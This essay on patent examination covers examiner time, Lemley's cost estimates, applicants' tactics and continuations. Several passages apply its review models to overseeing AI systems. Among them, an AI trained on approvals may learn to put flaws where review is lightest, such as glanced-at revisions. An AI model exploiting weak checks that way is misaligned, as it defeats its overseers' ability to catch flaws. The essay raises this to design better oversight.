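When a dispute does arise, validity gets far more attention than any examiner could give it. Lawyers and experts spend hundreds or even thousands of hours on it, and the accused company has a strong motive to find prior art. Lemley therefore preferred to save detailed review for those cases. One drawback is delay, since patents that reached a final decision on validity did so an average of 8.6 years after they were granted.

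Lemley then estimated the cost of doubling examination time from 18 hours to 36. Applicants spent about $20,000 on a typical new application, mostly on lawyers, and Lemley assumed that closer examination would raise this to $30,000. He put the extra cost at $1.52 billion a year, after allowing for cheaper repeat applications and a 10 percent fall in filings. Companies were spending about $2.1 billion a year on patent lawsuits and $524 million on negotiating licenses outside court. If the extra hours stopped 10 percent of patents, those costs would fall by $262 million, leaving a net loss of about $1.26 billion a year.

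The result held under several changes to the assumptions. If 15 percent of patents earned royalties and each cost more to license, the savings would rise only to $476 million. If the extra hours stopped 46 percent of the patents in disputes, the savings would be $1.21 billion, which is still too little.

But Lemley left one cost out of these tests. Owners of bad patents can demand payments from companies that would rather pay than fight. Lemley estimated that the extra hours would prevent at most $443 million of these payments a year, again assuming they stop 10 percent of patents. If that full amount is counted, every 10 percent of patents stopped saves $705 million, and doubling the hours pays for itself once it stops about 22 percent. Lemley considered the $443 million far too high, so the true break-even point is probably above 22 percent. The answer depends heavily on how many bad patents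 examiners would catch with more time, which Lemley had to guess.

Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges objected to relying on courts. In a passage quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), they argue that a patent's owner and a potential challenger often have very unequal incentives. A company that defeats a patent also frees its competitors from it, while the owner stands to lose the whole monopoly, so the owner has more reason to spend money on the dispute. If so, some bad patents that matter will survive because nobody finds them worth fighting.

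### Frakes and Wasserman's reply

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced Lemley's guesses with estimates based on examiners' promotions and reached the opposite conclusion. Using 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017, they estimated that doubling examiners' hours would cut patents granted by 27 percent, or about 80,000 a year, compared with Lemley's guess of 10 percent.

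To estimate the cost of more review, Frakes and Wasserman counted only what the office spends on examiners. Examiners complete about 430,000 applications a year at an average of 17.9 hours each, so doubling the time would add 7.7 million hours and cost $660 million. About 61 percent of that money would go to GS-14 examiners, who handle most applications.

The largest saving is in lawsuits. Applications handled by a GS-14 examiner led to 78 percent more assertions in court than those handled by a GS-7 examiner. From such differences, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling the hours would reduce patent-lawsuit pairs (one patent asserted in one lawsuit) from 5,561 to 3,125 a year. Each pair costs the two sides about $235,000 on average, so this would save $572 million. Because lawsuits come years after examination, Frakes and Wasserman discounted this to a present value of $491 million.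 They added $112 million for fewer challenges before the patent office's own judges and $301 million for lower legal fees during examination, for a total of $904 million.

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Rows two to four use Frakes and Wasserman's own alternative figures, and rows three and four discount lawsuit savings at 3 percent.

| Assumption | Yearly savings | Savings minus the $660 million cost |
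|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $904 million | +$244 million |
| Future savings discounted at 7 percent instead of 3 | $803 million | +$143 million |
| More lawsuits over small sums | $784 million | +$124 million |
| More lawsuits that settle early | $698 million | +$38 million |
| No savings on applicants' legal fees | $603 million | −$57 million |

Whether doubling examiners' hours is worth the money therefore depends on applicants' legal fees, which would have to fall by at least about $130 per application. Lemley had assumed that each new application would cost $10,000 more, although that figure included higher office fees.

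The evidence for a saving is the earlier estimate of 0.56 fewer rounds per application. At $2,500 per round, that would be worth about $600 million a year, though Frakes and Wasserman cautiously counted only half of that. But the estimate covers only applications with fewer than three office actions, so it leaves out the longest disputes, where an examiner with a stronger case might prolong the argument. A saving is plausible, but its size is much less certain.

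Neither calculation includes most of the harm that bad patents do outside the legal system. *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) lists higher prices, research that competitors abandon, and startups that cannot raise money because a dominant company holds a questionable patent among these harms. A small amount of such harm would change the result, because the $57 million shortfall in the last row is only about $700 each across 80,000 patents. The calculation also omits any losses from stricter examiners refusing patents on good inventions, which would count against more review.

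According to the review in Jotwell, the effects seen at promotions also might not hold if the office doubled every examiner's time, because it would need thousands of new examiners as good as the present ones. The review also raises the possibility that $660 million is too low, given that the office budgets nearly $3 billion a year for its patent work.

Frakes and Wasserman have better evidence than Lemley on how many patents extra time would stop, and Lemley's conclusion depends on that number being small. But the savings Frakes and Wasserman estimate exceed the costs by too little to show that doubling examination time would pay for itself in legal costs alone. The case for a smaller increase is stronger.

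### Diminishing returns and the "bad patents" premise

Patent office officials told GAO that giving examiners more time brings diminishing returns and that surveys show applicants are satisfied with current quality and speed. Returns almost certainly do diminish, but that is little evidence that examiners already have the right amount of time. In the simple model, the first two hours beyond 20 catch about five more invalid applications per hour, while doubling the time to 40 hours catches only 2.3 more per added hour. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to add a few hours before adding 20. Applicants benefit from false grants, so their satisfaction is poor evidence about harm to everyone else.

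IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* objects that the study starts from the premise that the system is full of bad patents. Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded the site, calls it irrational to expect perfection from an application that costs $10,000 to $20,000 when challengers may spend over $1 million attacking the patent. He also rejects the assumption that an examiner with more time would find the best prior art. The article also asks by whose standard, and at what date, a patent counts as invalid.

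This complaint is partly right, because the calculation counts every avoided lawsuit as a saving, whether or not the patent was valid. By that measure, refusing every application would count as a success, since it would save about $1.3 billion a year in litigation. The argument therefore needs separate evidence that the patents stopped by extra hours are mostly bad ones. The comparison with Europe and Japan provides some, since few of the extra patents that hurried examiners grant would have passed there. Quinn's point about cost is weaker, because another hour of examination can be worthwhile even if examination remains imperfect.

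### Where to spend the next hour

Lemley and his critics mostly discuss increasing the time spent on every application by the same proportion. But Lemley's central observation, that a few patents matter far more than the rest, suggests dividing the hours unequally. Meurer takes the shortage of examiners' time as given and asks how to set priorities according to the social cost of each kind of mistake.

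The model of one-sided error gives a rule for this. With v again the chance of a flaw and k the rate of finding it per hour, suppose that accepting a flawed item would do harm H. After t hours without finding anything, another hour is worth roughly:

k · v · exp(−kt) · H

The value of another hour of review is the chance, judged before the review starts, that the hour reveals a flaw the earlier hours missed, multiplied by the harm avoided. A reviewer with a fixed budget does best by spending each hour where this value is greatest. An organization that can afford to hire more reviewers should add hours until the value falls to the cost of an hour.

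Suppose an overseer has 100 hours to check 100 code changes written by an AI system. Each change has a 10 percent chance of a flaw, and k is 0.5. A flaw does 1 unit of harm in any of the 90 routine changes and 20 units in any of the 10 critical ones. If the overseer spends an hour on each change, the expected harm from missed flaws is 17.6 units. Under the rule, the overseer instead spends about 24 minutes on each routine change and 6.4 hours on each critical one, which cuts the expected harm to 8.2 units in the same total time.

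The chance of finding a flaw can be much lower than the chance that one exists. If the only evidence against a patent is an unrecorded sale, more searching is wasted, however important the patent is. The formula also assumes that the first minutes of review are the most productive, but a reviewer may have to read for an hour before they can find anything. In that case it is better to review some items properly and skip others than to glance at all of them. Meurer also warns that applicants respond to priorities. If the people or systems under review can tell which items get little attention, flaws will tend to concentrate in those items, so even low-stakes items need some random checks.

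Under the rule, the patent office should give extra time first to senior examiners, who have the fewest hours, as Frakes and Wasserman also suggest. The harder problem is that nobody knows at filing which patents will matter. Lemley saw merit in a system like Japan's, where an owner registers an invention and the office examines it only on request. The owner cannot enforce the patent without an examination, so asking for one reveals that the patent is valuable.

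### Errors that can wait and errors that cannot

A developer could treat many AI outputs the same way, with a quick check at first and a thorough one before anyone relies on the result. Suppose checking every output thoroughly at the start costs $100 each and catches a flaw in 5 percent of them, but people end up using only 2 percent. Checking 1,000 outputs then costs $100,000 and prevents one harmful flaw, so it is worth the money only if such a flaw would cost more than that. For draft code that a programmer will test again before release, delaying the thorough check is often cheaper.

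If the output takes effect at once, every flaw counts, and the same check is worthwhile when a flaw costs more than $2,000. Examples include sending money, deleting the only copy of a database and publishing instructions for a weapon. Lemley's argument fails for these actions because there is no later stage when a careful reviewer could undo the damage. Even when outputs are reversible, waiting works only if something triggers the second review. In patent law, a company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for flaws in the patent. With accepted code, nobody may have a reason to look for a subtle security hole until an attacker finds it.

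Approvals used for training are also hard to take back. An overseer's verdict can label an output as good or bad work for the AI system to learn from. Correcting a wrong label later does not remove what the system has already learned from it. Developers with a fixed number of hours therefore have to choose between many quick labels and fewer careful ones.

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of a system produces acceptable work more often, and each label is correct with probability p. By a standard statistical result, random mistakes shrink the observed difference between the versions to 2p − 1 times the true difference, while sampling noise stays about the same. The value of N labels is then roughly proportional to N(2p − 1)². Doubling the time per label halves N, so it is worthwhile only if it more than doubles (2p − 1)².

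If ten-minute labels are 70 percent accurate and twenty-minute labels are 80 percent accurate, the squared term more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.36, so the slower labels are better. If forty minutes raises accuracy only to 85 percent, the term rises to 0.49, which is less than double, so the developer should stop at twenty minutes and collect more labels.

The patent evidence gives a reason to doubt that hurried mistakes are random, because examiners with less time specifically make fewer obviousness rejections, which are laborious. If a ten-minute check never reveals a certain kind of flaw, training on labels from that check will reward an AI system for producing the flaw, and adding more labels of the same quality cannot fix this.

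A developer can guard against it by setting aside part of the budget for long reviews of randomly chosen outputs that passed the quick check. If 200 such reviews find 10 flawed outputs, about 5 percent of the approved outputs are flawed, give or take three percentage points. The developer also learns what kinds of flaw the quick check misses and can spend more time on the outputs most likely to contain them.

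## How applicants exploit limited review time

Patent lawyers know the credit system well, and examiners in some of GAO's focus groups said that applicants take advantage of it. The calculations so far assume that applicants don't respond to how examiners divide their hours. The suspect practices all have innocent explanations too, and the records seldom show which explanation is correct.

### Broad claims, then a late rewrite

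An applicant can file very broad claims, wait for the first rejection and then rewrite them. By then the examiner has spent most of the available hours searching for prior art on claims that no longer matter. In a fiscal year 2023 patent office survey that GAO quotes, examiners described applicants who "write initial claims that are so broad they obscure the purported invention", which the examiners thought was meant to force an allowance. An examiner in a focus group said that applicants rewrite the entire set of claims and "I can't reexamine the entire thing in 4 hours", the time that examiner gets for a final rejection.

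Many examiners get less than four hours for a final rejection. An examiner with about 32 hours per application would get four, but the average is 20 hours, which leaves only 2.5 for a final rejection.

In the simple model from earlier, an examiner who finds flaws at a rate of 0.1 per hour and spends 12.5 hours on the first action has a 29 percent chance of missing a flaw in the opening claims. If the applicant then rewrites the claims so that the first search no longer applies, and the examiner has 2.5 hours for the new ones, the chance of missing a flaw rises to 78 percent. The real gap is smaller because part of the first search usually still applies. The applicant also cannot add anything missing from the original specification, so an examiner can try to guess the likely fallback features and search for them in advance, though this helps less when the specification describes dozens of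 them.

Obviousness rejections are the most vulnerable to limited review time, because each feature the applicant adds requires the examiner to search again and find a new reason for combining it with the rest. Lu, Myers and Beliveau (2017), in *USPTO Patent Prosecution Research Data*, found an obviousness rejection in 79 percent of 4.4 million office actions that rejected or objected to claims.

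Patent office officials gave GAO an innocent explanation for broad opening claims. At filing, a company may not know whether an invention will sell, so it spends little on the first set of claims and more once the commercial value is clear. Applicants also have no duty to search before filing, and many have to learn what already exists from the examiner's first action. Meurer describes a broad opening as the usual start of a bargaining session. *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, by Frakes and Wasserman, summarizes research by Lemley and Bhaven Sampat showing that the vast majority of issued patents were amended during examination. Because the practice is so common, a broad opening is poor evidence of bad faith. It also puts the applicant at a disadvantage, since examiners grant applications with narrower opening claims more often and finish them sooner.

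Researchers could separate tactics from ordinary bargaining by comparing how heavily the same law firm rewrites claims when the examiner has many hours and when the examiner has few. Without such a test, the evidence for deliberate exploitation comes mostly from examiners, who have an interest in getting more credit for late work. But the applicant's motive doesn't affect the error rate, because an examiner whose applicant rewrites everything is left with the same 2.5 hours whether or not the applicant is honest.

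The office has recently tightened late review. According to Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO*, in December 2024 the office ended a popular program that let examiners consider amendments after a final rejection without a paid request for continued examination. Since October 2025, examiners have received credit for only one interview per application. Interviews are a quick way to ask what the applicant really wants to protect, so with fewer of them examiners will probably have to guess more.

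### Long disclosure lists

Applicants must disclose the relevant prior art they know of to the examiner, but they can add hundreds of marginal documents to the list. Examiners told GAO that applicants do this knowing that nobody may have time to read everything. An applicant who lists a damaging patent as number 140 of 200 has disclosed it, but the examiner may never take it in. Examiners get an extra hour for a list of 50 documents, which is 72 seconds per document.

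About 13 percent of disclosure statements contain more than 50 items and 4 percent contain more than 200, according to patent office figures in Sterne Kessler's *New Information Disclosure Statement Fees Apply to Reexamination and Reissue*. The office estimates that large lists cost it $10 million a year, which would pay for about 103,000 hours of examination at $97 an hour. If all those hours came from 13 percent of the 430,000 applications completed each year, each of those applications would lose nearly two hours, or about a fifth of its search time.

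The length of an applicant's document list only roughly indicates how long it takes to review. In spring 2024 the patent office collected 236 survey responses from 36 senior examiners in its research unit. Of the lists with more than 100 documents, 29 percent took less than an hour to review and 41 percent took three to four hours. An examiner who gets through 100 documents in an hour spends 36 seconds on each, which is enough to discard something irrelevant but hardly enough to understand a difficult patent.

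The office then tested whether the lists affect decisions. One group of examiners searched for prior art before reading the list. Another group decided whether the application was patentable before reading the list. In preliminary results reported by GAO, about 93 percent of the second group did not change their first office action after reading it.

This might mean that a competent search already finds the documents on the list that matter. But these examiners had decided before they opened the list, and changing a decision means more work. Some may have kept a wrong decision because they skimmed past the document that should have changed it. The test was also small. The research unit had 36 examiners, and if the figure came from one change among 15 people, the true share who would change their decision could be anywhere from almost zero to about 30 percent.

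Reading a list would be a good use of an examiner's time even if it changed only 7 percent of first actions. If the reading takes an hour, the examiner spends about 14 hours for each change. In the simple model, an extra hour of searching after the first 20 catches a flaw in only about 0.5 percent of applications, or one for every 185 hours. The two figures are not quite comparable, because some of the changes may be trivial, such as an extra citation in a rejection that would have held anyway. A more direct test of overload would be to put a document that defeats a claim into lists of 20 and 200 items and count how often examiners notice it.

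Better evidence shows how seldom examiners use the prior art that applicants submit. Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010), in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, followed the examination of 1,564 patents, a random 1 percent of those issued in 2007. Applicants supplied more than three-quarters of the listed prior art but only 12.7 percent of the documents that examiners used in rejections, according to a summary of the draft in Zura's *Study: Applicant-Submitted Art is Largely Ignored by Examiners* (2010). Examiners used about 2 percent of the US patents that applicants listed, 2.9 percent of the foreign patents and 1.1 percent of everything else.

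By these figures, a document the examiner found was at least 20 times as likely to appear in a rejection as one the applicant submitted. This ratio overstates how much examiners neglect applicants' documents, because an examiner typically records only the most relevant search results, while a cautious applicant lists everything. The sample also includes only granted patents, so it leaves out applications that failed because of documents the applicant submitted.

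Cotropia and colleagues considered whether examiners rarely used the documents applicants listed because applicants had drafted their claims around them, but examiners rarely used even documents that arrived late. Examiners also seemed to neglect documents that foreign patent offices had found for the same invention, which ought to be better than average. Cotropia and colleagues preferred the psychological explanation that people value what they find themselves over what others hand them. A patent blog post, *Do US patent examiners consider applicant-submitted prior art?* (2014), points out that this explanation lacks the rigor of the rest of the study. Examiners who are short of time might sensibly rely on their own searches.

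An anonymous examiner who replied to Zura gave a simpler explanation, saying that 95 percent of the time applicants cite documents unrelated to the claims, and that examiners routinely use the rest. If that were right, examiners would use around 5 percent of the documents they receive, not the 1 to 3 percent they actually use. Irrelevance could then explain most of the unused citations, but not all.

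Later challenges to patents give some idea of how often a decisive document sits unread on an applicant's list. In inter partes review, a rival asks the patent office's own judges to cancel a granted patent because of earlier patents or publications. USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) reports that 93 percent of the findings against a patent relied on at least one document the examiner had not had, and only about 7 percent rested entirely on documents already in the file. Challengers have a reason to bring new documents, because the judges can decline to reconsider material the office has already seen. Still, the 7 percent should be higher if applicants often buried the decisive document in a list, so the main harm from long lists is probably the examiner time they take up.

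### Documents left out or sent late

Applicants can also leave out a damaging document and hope that the examiner's short search misses it. This is hard to prove, because the law requires applicants to disclose only what they know. According to research that Frakes and Wasserman summarize, examiners added an average of 63 percent of the citations in patents granted from 2001 to 2003, and all of the citations in 40 percent of those patents. Many of those applicants may never have looked for prior art. Sampat found that applicants contribute more of the prior art for important inventions, measured by later citations, paid renewals and the number of related filings. This suggests that applicants are able to search but often choose not to know about prior art when a patent isn't worth the effort.

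Researchers can get closer to proving intent by checking whether a company omits patents it has cited before and so must know about. But counts of missing citations can be too high. Lu and colleagues explain that when the applicant and the examiner both cite a document, the patent's front page credits only the examiner, so some documents that look withheld were on the applicant's list.

Withholding may also gain applicants less than they hope. If examiners hardly use applicants' lists, leaving a document off makes little difference, because examiners would have had to find it themselves anyway. Zura reports this as one implication of the citation study.

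Applicants can also time their disclosures. They send the first list of earlier patents before the office chooses an examiner and can send others afterward. Barber and Diestre (2022), in *Can firms avoid tough patent examiners through examiner-shopping?*, argue that citations influence who gets the application, so a company gains by first citing patents that lenient examiners handled and holding back those that tough examiners handled until after the assignment. They found this pattern in 9,763 applications from 2000 to 2006. The companies that did this had the most to gain because they were developing important technologies in fields crowded with overlapping patents. They did it mainly where lawsuits were rare, since lenient examiners grant weaker patents, which are more likely to fail in court.

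Late citations are often innocent. A foreign office may find a document while examining the same invention, and the applicant then has to disclose it. But that would not explain why the late documents came disproportionately from tough examiners' files. It is unclear whether the tactic worked. Former supervisors told Frakes and Wasserman that they did not assess an application's substance before assigning it, so citations could have had little effect on which examiner within an art unit received it. Companies may have been trying to influence a nearly random choice. Since 2020, an algorithm has matched applications to examiners by classification, so an applicant who wants to choose an examiner now has more reason to try to influence the classification.

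### Steering toward a lenient examiner

A lawyer could describe a system for approving payments as a business method, a security technique or a database, and that choice affects the application's classification and therefore its art unit. In *Why Your Patent Examiner Has No Reason to Allow*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a patent attorney says they use data on examiners when drafting a specification "to steer toward a favorable art unit".

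Allowance rates can differ widely between art units. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) gives rates of 6.8 and 4.3 percent for two units that handled business methods, when the patent office as a whole granted about two-thirds of applications. Some of the gap reflects the applications themselves, many of which were filed before courts changed the rules on business methods. The figures also come from limited samples. Still, an applicant whose invention could plausibly fit another unit had a strong reason to avoid these two.

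Examiners within a field also differ. The promotion studies found that the same examiner's grant rate differed by 10 to 19 percentage points between the most junior and most senior grades. Lemley and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that examiners who were more experienced or who systematically cited less prior art granted more often. Frakes and Wasserman report that Doug Lichtman compared claims at filing and at grant in about 2,200 applications, and attributed about two-thirds of the variation in editing strictness to the individual examiner. Frakes and Wasserman also found, in more than 1.5 million applications, that the year an examiner was hired affected their grant rate for the rest of their career.

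A lawyer may have a good reason to steer an application, since an examiner who knows the technology will understand it faster and search in the right places. Misrouting is common even when nobody intends it. In a 2016 survey, 75 percent of examiners said they had encountered misclassified applications. Examiners told the office that getting one reassigned takes so long that they often keep it and examine unfamiliar technology, which makes steering hard to undo. GAO also notes that a misclassified application, once granted, becomes prior art filed in the wrong place, where later examiners may not find it.

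Applicants would have less to gain if examiners varied less. Senior examiners had little oversight for years, but the rules for fiscal year 2026 require supervisors to review their first actions, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Differences between supervisors will then matter more.

### The duty of candor and its side effects

The main legal defense against these tactics is the duty of candor, which requires applicants to disclose information they know to be material to patentability. If a court finds that an applicant deliberately deceived the patent office (inequitable conduct), it can refuse to enforce the whole patent. The penalty seems to fall on risky behavior, since patents that courts have held unenforceable disclosed less prior art and spent longer in examination than other patents.

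An applicant can lose the patent for leaving out one relevant document, but faces almost no penalty for adding an irrelevant one. Patent office officials told GAO that fear of losing the patent may explain why applicants submit long lists of documents. Mark Summerfield made the same argument in a reply to Zura, writing that applicants find it safer to disclose too much than too little. In *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011), the Federal Circuit made inequitable conduct much harder to prove, but the long lists have persisted, perhaps out of habit or because the penalty is just as severe when it does apply.

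AI search tools could lengthen the lists of documents that applicants submit. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that an exchange with an AI system can trigger the duty to disclose because of the information it gives the applicant. As searching gets easier, applicants will know about more documents and have more to disclose.

Since January 2025 the patent office has charged applicants extra for submitting many documents. Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Establishes New Fees for More Than Fifty Cumulative IDS References* lists the fees as $200 for more than 50 documents in total, $500 for more than 100 and $800 for more than 200. These fees are small compared with the risk of leaving a document out. If a patent is worth $1 million, an applicant should pay $200 to list a document whenever the chance that omitting it would destroy the patent is above 1 in 5,000. Once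 an applicant has paid for the 51st document, the next 49 cost nothing extra. The fees are therefore likely to deter applicants who carelessly list 55 documents more than those who deliberately list 300.

The office also charges by the number of claims, and Troutman Pepper's *Understanding the USPTO’s Final Rule on Fee Adjustments for Patent Applications* (2024) lists excessive claims among the practices the new fees address. These fees limit how much text an examiner has to review. They do little to stop applicants from starting with broad claims and rewriting them late, because an applicant can replace 20 claims with 20 different ones without changing the total.

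Abolishing the duty might not produce better lists. One reader replied to Zura that European applicants, who face no such penalty, cite only close prior art because they want to overcome it before grant. But a former European examiner in the same discussion recalled that few applicants cited really relevant documents.

### When flaws move to the least-checked stage

In all of these cases, applicants gain by putting effort, or weak material, where the examiner has the least time to check it. Late rewrites therefore change the best way to divide review time. Suppose an examiner has 15 hours, and each flawed application has its flaw either in the opening claims or only in the rewritten ones. If the examiner spends 12.5 hours on the opening claims and 2.5 on the rewrite, they miss 29 percent of the early flaws and 78 percent of the late ones. With an even split, they would miss 47 percent of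 each.

The current division of time is therefore better as long as fewer than about 38 percent of the flaws are in the rewritten claims. But it gives applicants a reason to raise that share, and once enough of them do, the even split catches more flaws. If the people under review can see the schedule, a reviewer who allots time according to where past flaws were will keep adjusting after the flaws have moved.

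A developer who carefully checks an AI system's first attempt at a code change but only glances at the revision has the same weakness. If training rewards whatever gets approved, the AI system can learn to exploit this weakness without planning to. The patent office could give examiners more credit for amendments that make larger changes. A developer could likewise base the time for a second review on how much of the code changed, so that a revision that replaces most of it gets nearly as much time as a new submission.

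## Repeat filings and continuations

An applicant who rewrites an application late in a round of examination gets a quick second look within that round. US law also lets applicants pay for more rounds, with no general limit on how many, so many bad applications can eventually get through even if examiners seldom err on any single decision.

### Three ways to keep going

Suppose an application describes a car with a fabric top, a heated steering wheel and a folding seat, and the examiner has issued a final rejection of the claim to the heated wheel.

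To request continued examination, the applicant pays a fee and submits amended claims, new arguments or new evidence. The examiner then withdraws the final rejection and reviews the application again. Since January 2025, the fee has been $1,500 for the first request and $2,860 for each later one, according to Juristat.

A continuation is a separate application that can become a separate patent. Its new claims might cover a heated wheel that works only when the top is down. Because it keeps the parent's filing date, the examiner may use only prior art from before that date. The applicant must file it while the parent is pending, but can then file another continuation while the first is pending, and so on. All the resulting patents expire 20 years after the original filing, so later ones last less time.

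A divisional is for a second invention, which a request for continued examination cannot cover. If the examiner decides that the wheel and the seat are separate inventions, the applicant must choose one, say the wheel, and can move the seat to a divisional, which also keeps the original date. This is not really a retry, because nobody has examined the seat yet. But applicants can also file divisionals voluntarily. Righi, Cannito and Vladasel (2023), in *Continuing Patent Applications at the USPTO*, found that in 22 percent of the original applications that led to a divisional, the examiner had never required a choice. A voluntary divisional has the same legal benefits as a continuation, and Righi and colleagues knew of nobody who checks that applicants use the right label.

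A "final" rejection therefore ends only one round of examination. An applicant who loses an appeal can pursue different claims in a continuation. The case ends only when the applicant gives up or is satisfied, and even after the examiner allows the claims, the applicant can file a continuation to seek broader ones. The rare exception is extreme delay, as in *In re Bogese* (2002), where the Federal Circuit let the office refuse an applicant who had filed 12 continuations over eight years without moving the case forward.

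### The arithmetic of retries

If an examiner mistakenly grants a bad application with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.2, at least one of four attempts succeeds 59 percent of the time. To keep the overall chance at 20 percent, the examiner would have to cut the error rate on each attempt to 5.4 percent. In the earlier model, where the examiner finds flaws at a rate of 0.1 per hour, that means spending 29 hours on each attempt instead of 16.

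Retries also allow valid applications to be approved after an examiner wrongly rejects them. The table covers 1,000 applications, 400 of them invalid, with an assumed examiner error rate of 20 percent for both valid and invalid applications.

| Attempts allowed | Invalid applications granted | Valid applications refused | Invalid share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 14% |
| 2 | 144 | 24 | 20% |
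| 4 | 236 | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 357 | 0 | 37% |

The second attempt adds grants for 96 valid applications and 64 invalid ones. The third and fourth together add only 23 valid grants and 92 invalid ones. Hardly any valid applications are left by then, so most of those still being refiled are invalid.

Real attempts are not independent. An examiner who has found a damaging document still has it the next time, and about three-quarters of continuing applications (continuations, divisionals and similar filings) go to the examiner who handled the parent application. Some flaws are also easier to see than others. Suppose an examiner always catches the flaw in half of the bad applications and misses it 40 percent of the time in the other half. The error rate on the first attempt is still 20 percent, but only 44 percent of the bad applications get through within four attempts.

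Other effects make retries more likely to succeed. Applicants learn from each rejection which documents the examiner has and how the examiner reads the claims, so they can write the next version to avoid both. If the chance of a mistaken grant rises from 20 percent on the first attempt to 30, 40 and then 50 percent on the next three, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is 83 percent. Some examiners also return to a case one to two years after their last action and have to relearn it, as Tu notes in *Understanding the Backlog Problems Associated with Requests for Continued Examination Practice*. And 27 percent of continuing applications go to a different examiner, who may be more lenient.

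### Do applicants wear examiners down?

Mark Lemley and Kimberly Moore argued in 2004 that persistent applicants wear examiners down. As Righi and colleagues explain the argument, an examiner can get rid of a determined applicant only by allowing the application, so the applicant keeps filing until the examiner accepts claims that are too broad. Examiners also receive less credit for reopened applications, which adds to the pressure.

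Grant rates show how much persistence might matter, but researchers disagree about how to calculate them. In *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent*, Carley, Hegde and Alan Marco followed 2.15 million applications filed between 1996 and 2005. They tracked the applications until June 2013, according to NYU Stern's *New Research Finds That Getting a Patent is Becoming More Difficult*. Of these, 55.8 percent became patents without the applicant using continuation procedures to create related applications. That figure probably covers more than first attempts, because it seems to include applications reopened by a request for continued examination.

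Including continuations raises the grant rate, perhaps by a lot. Ebert (2004) puts the usual rate at 62 to 68 percent, but reports that Quillen and Webster got at least 85 percent, and possibly 97, after adjusting for continuing applications. Suppose the office closes 100 applications, 65 as patents and 35 as abandoned. If 20 of the abandoned ones were replaced by continuations that are among the 65 patents, there were only 80 inventions, and 81 percent of them got a patent. Ebert calls Quillen and Webster's analysis flawed. One problem is that it treated divisionals as repeat attempts, although a divisional normally seeks a patent on something the examiner has not yet judged.

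*The Real-Time View* (Crouch 2026) put the allowance rate at about 75 percent of resolved applications. But a grant rate cannot show that applicants wear examiners down, because an applicant who narrows a claim after each rejection may end up deserving the patent.

The timing of continuations counts against the argument. Righi and colleagues studied about 4.6 million original applications filed from November 2000 to the end of 2018. Rejections had little effect on whether applicants filed a continuing application, but filings jumped after the examiner allowed the claims. Applicants now mostly use continuations to add to a patent they have already secured.

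Until 1995, a US patent lasted 17 years from the date of grant, and the patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent. An applicant could repeatedly abandon an application and replace it with a continuation, keeping the invention hidden, then surprise an established industry with a patent years later. In some years, up to 90 percent of patents from continuations had only abandoned applications as parents. After Congress changed the term to 20 years from filing, that share soon fell below 20 percent. Since late 2000, the office has also published most applications after 18 months.

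Lemley and Moore's argument now applies better to requests for continued examination. *Rapid Rise in the Request for Continued Examination Backlog* (2014), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, found that applicants had become more willing to file these requests after a final rejection. Junior examiners' cases were more likely to lead to requests, which fits the finding that junior examiners reject more. Neither finding shows that examiners give in. A better test would measure how often examiners allow claims that have barely changed since the same examiner last rejected them.

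### Writing claims after a standard is published

Continuations also let applicants wait to see what other companies build. The best evidence comes from *Patenting Inventions or Inventing Patents* (Righi and Simcoe, 2022), which studies technical standards, such as those that let phones and networks work together. While a committee is drafting a standard, several designs are possible. Once it publishes the standard, manufacturers commit to one design, and a patent covering that design applies to all the manufacturers.

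An applicant with a pending application can therefore read the standard and write claims to match it, as long as the original specification supports them. The standard cannot invalidate those claims, because the continuation keeps the earlier date. Wi-LAN, a licensing company, sued LG Electronics over a patent filed in 2012. LG argued that a wireless standard published in 2008 already contained the invention, but the court denied its motion because the patent's date went back to 1999. Wi-LAN's original patent led to 32 continuations over 18 years, and 12 of the resulting patents were litigated.

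Applicants may legally add claims to cover a competitor's product. In *Kingsdown v. Hollister* (1988), the Federal Circuit wrote that "there is nothing improper, illegal or inequitable" in doing so.

To measure how common the practice is, Righi and Simcoe used the lists of relevant patents that companies give to standards bodies. They compared 5,487 applications linked to standards with 47,625 others from the same quarter and the same examiners. On average, an application had a 1.2 percent chance of leading to a continuation in any quarter. Publication of the standard raised that chance by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model, an increase of 80 to 121 percent. Of the continuations linked to standards, 84 percent came after publication.

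One weakness is that filings for the standards group were already rising faster before publication. Companies on the committee see drafts, so they may have started filing early. Righi and Simcoe also compared standards applications with others that had led to the same number of continuations before publication. Filings in these two groups followed similar trends beforehand, and the increase afterward was 88 to 96 percent. But this comparison leaves out most of the standards applications that already had continuations, which may be the most valuable.

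The increase was larger when the examiner was more lenient, measured by how often they granted other applications. Each standard deviation of leniency added about 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. Since the same examiner usually handles the continuation, applicants seem to learn who is lenient and come back with more claims. Some observers also told Righi and Simcoe privately that examiners like continuations, which can take less work than new applications for the same credit.

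Companies that mainly license patents responded most, with an increase of 1.9 to 3.5 points. Product makers came next, at 1.5 to 2.4 points, perhaps because a larger portfolio helps them bargain with other patent owners. Component makers showed no increase.

Some evidence also suggests that applicants were tailoring their claims. Examiners were about 8 percentage points more likely to object that a continuation was too similar to an earlier patent if it was filed after publication (the base rate was about 50 percent). Among patents on the same standard, claims from different companies and patent families shared more words after publication, though the difference was small after adjusting for other features of the applications.

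About 2 percent of the patents linked to standards led to a lawsuit. Patents filed after publication were 0.87 percentage points more likely to lead to one than those filed before, a relative increase of 42 percent. Each year of delay added about 0.25 points. Late claims may cause disputes, but applicants may also put more work into patents that were worth litigating anyway.
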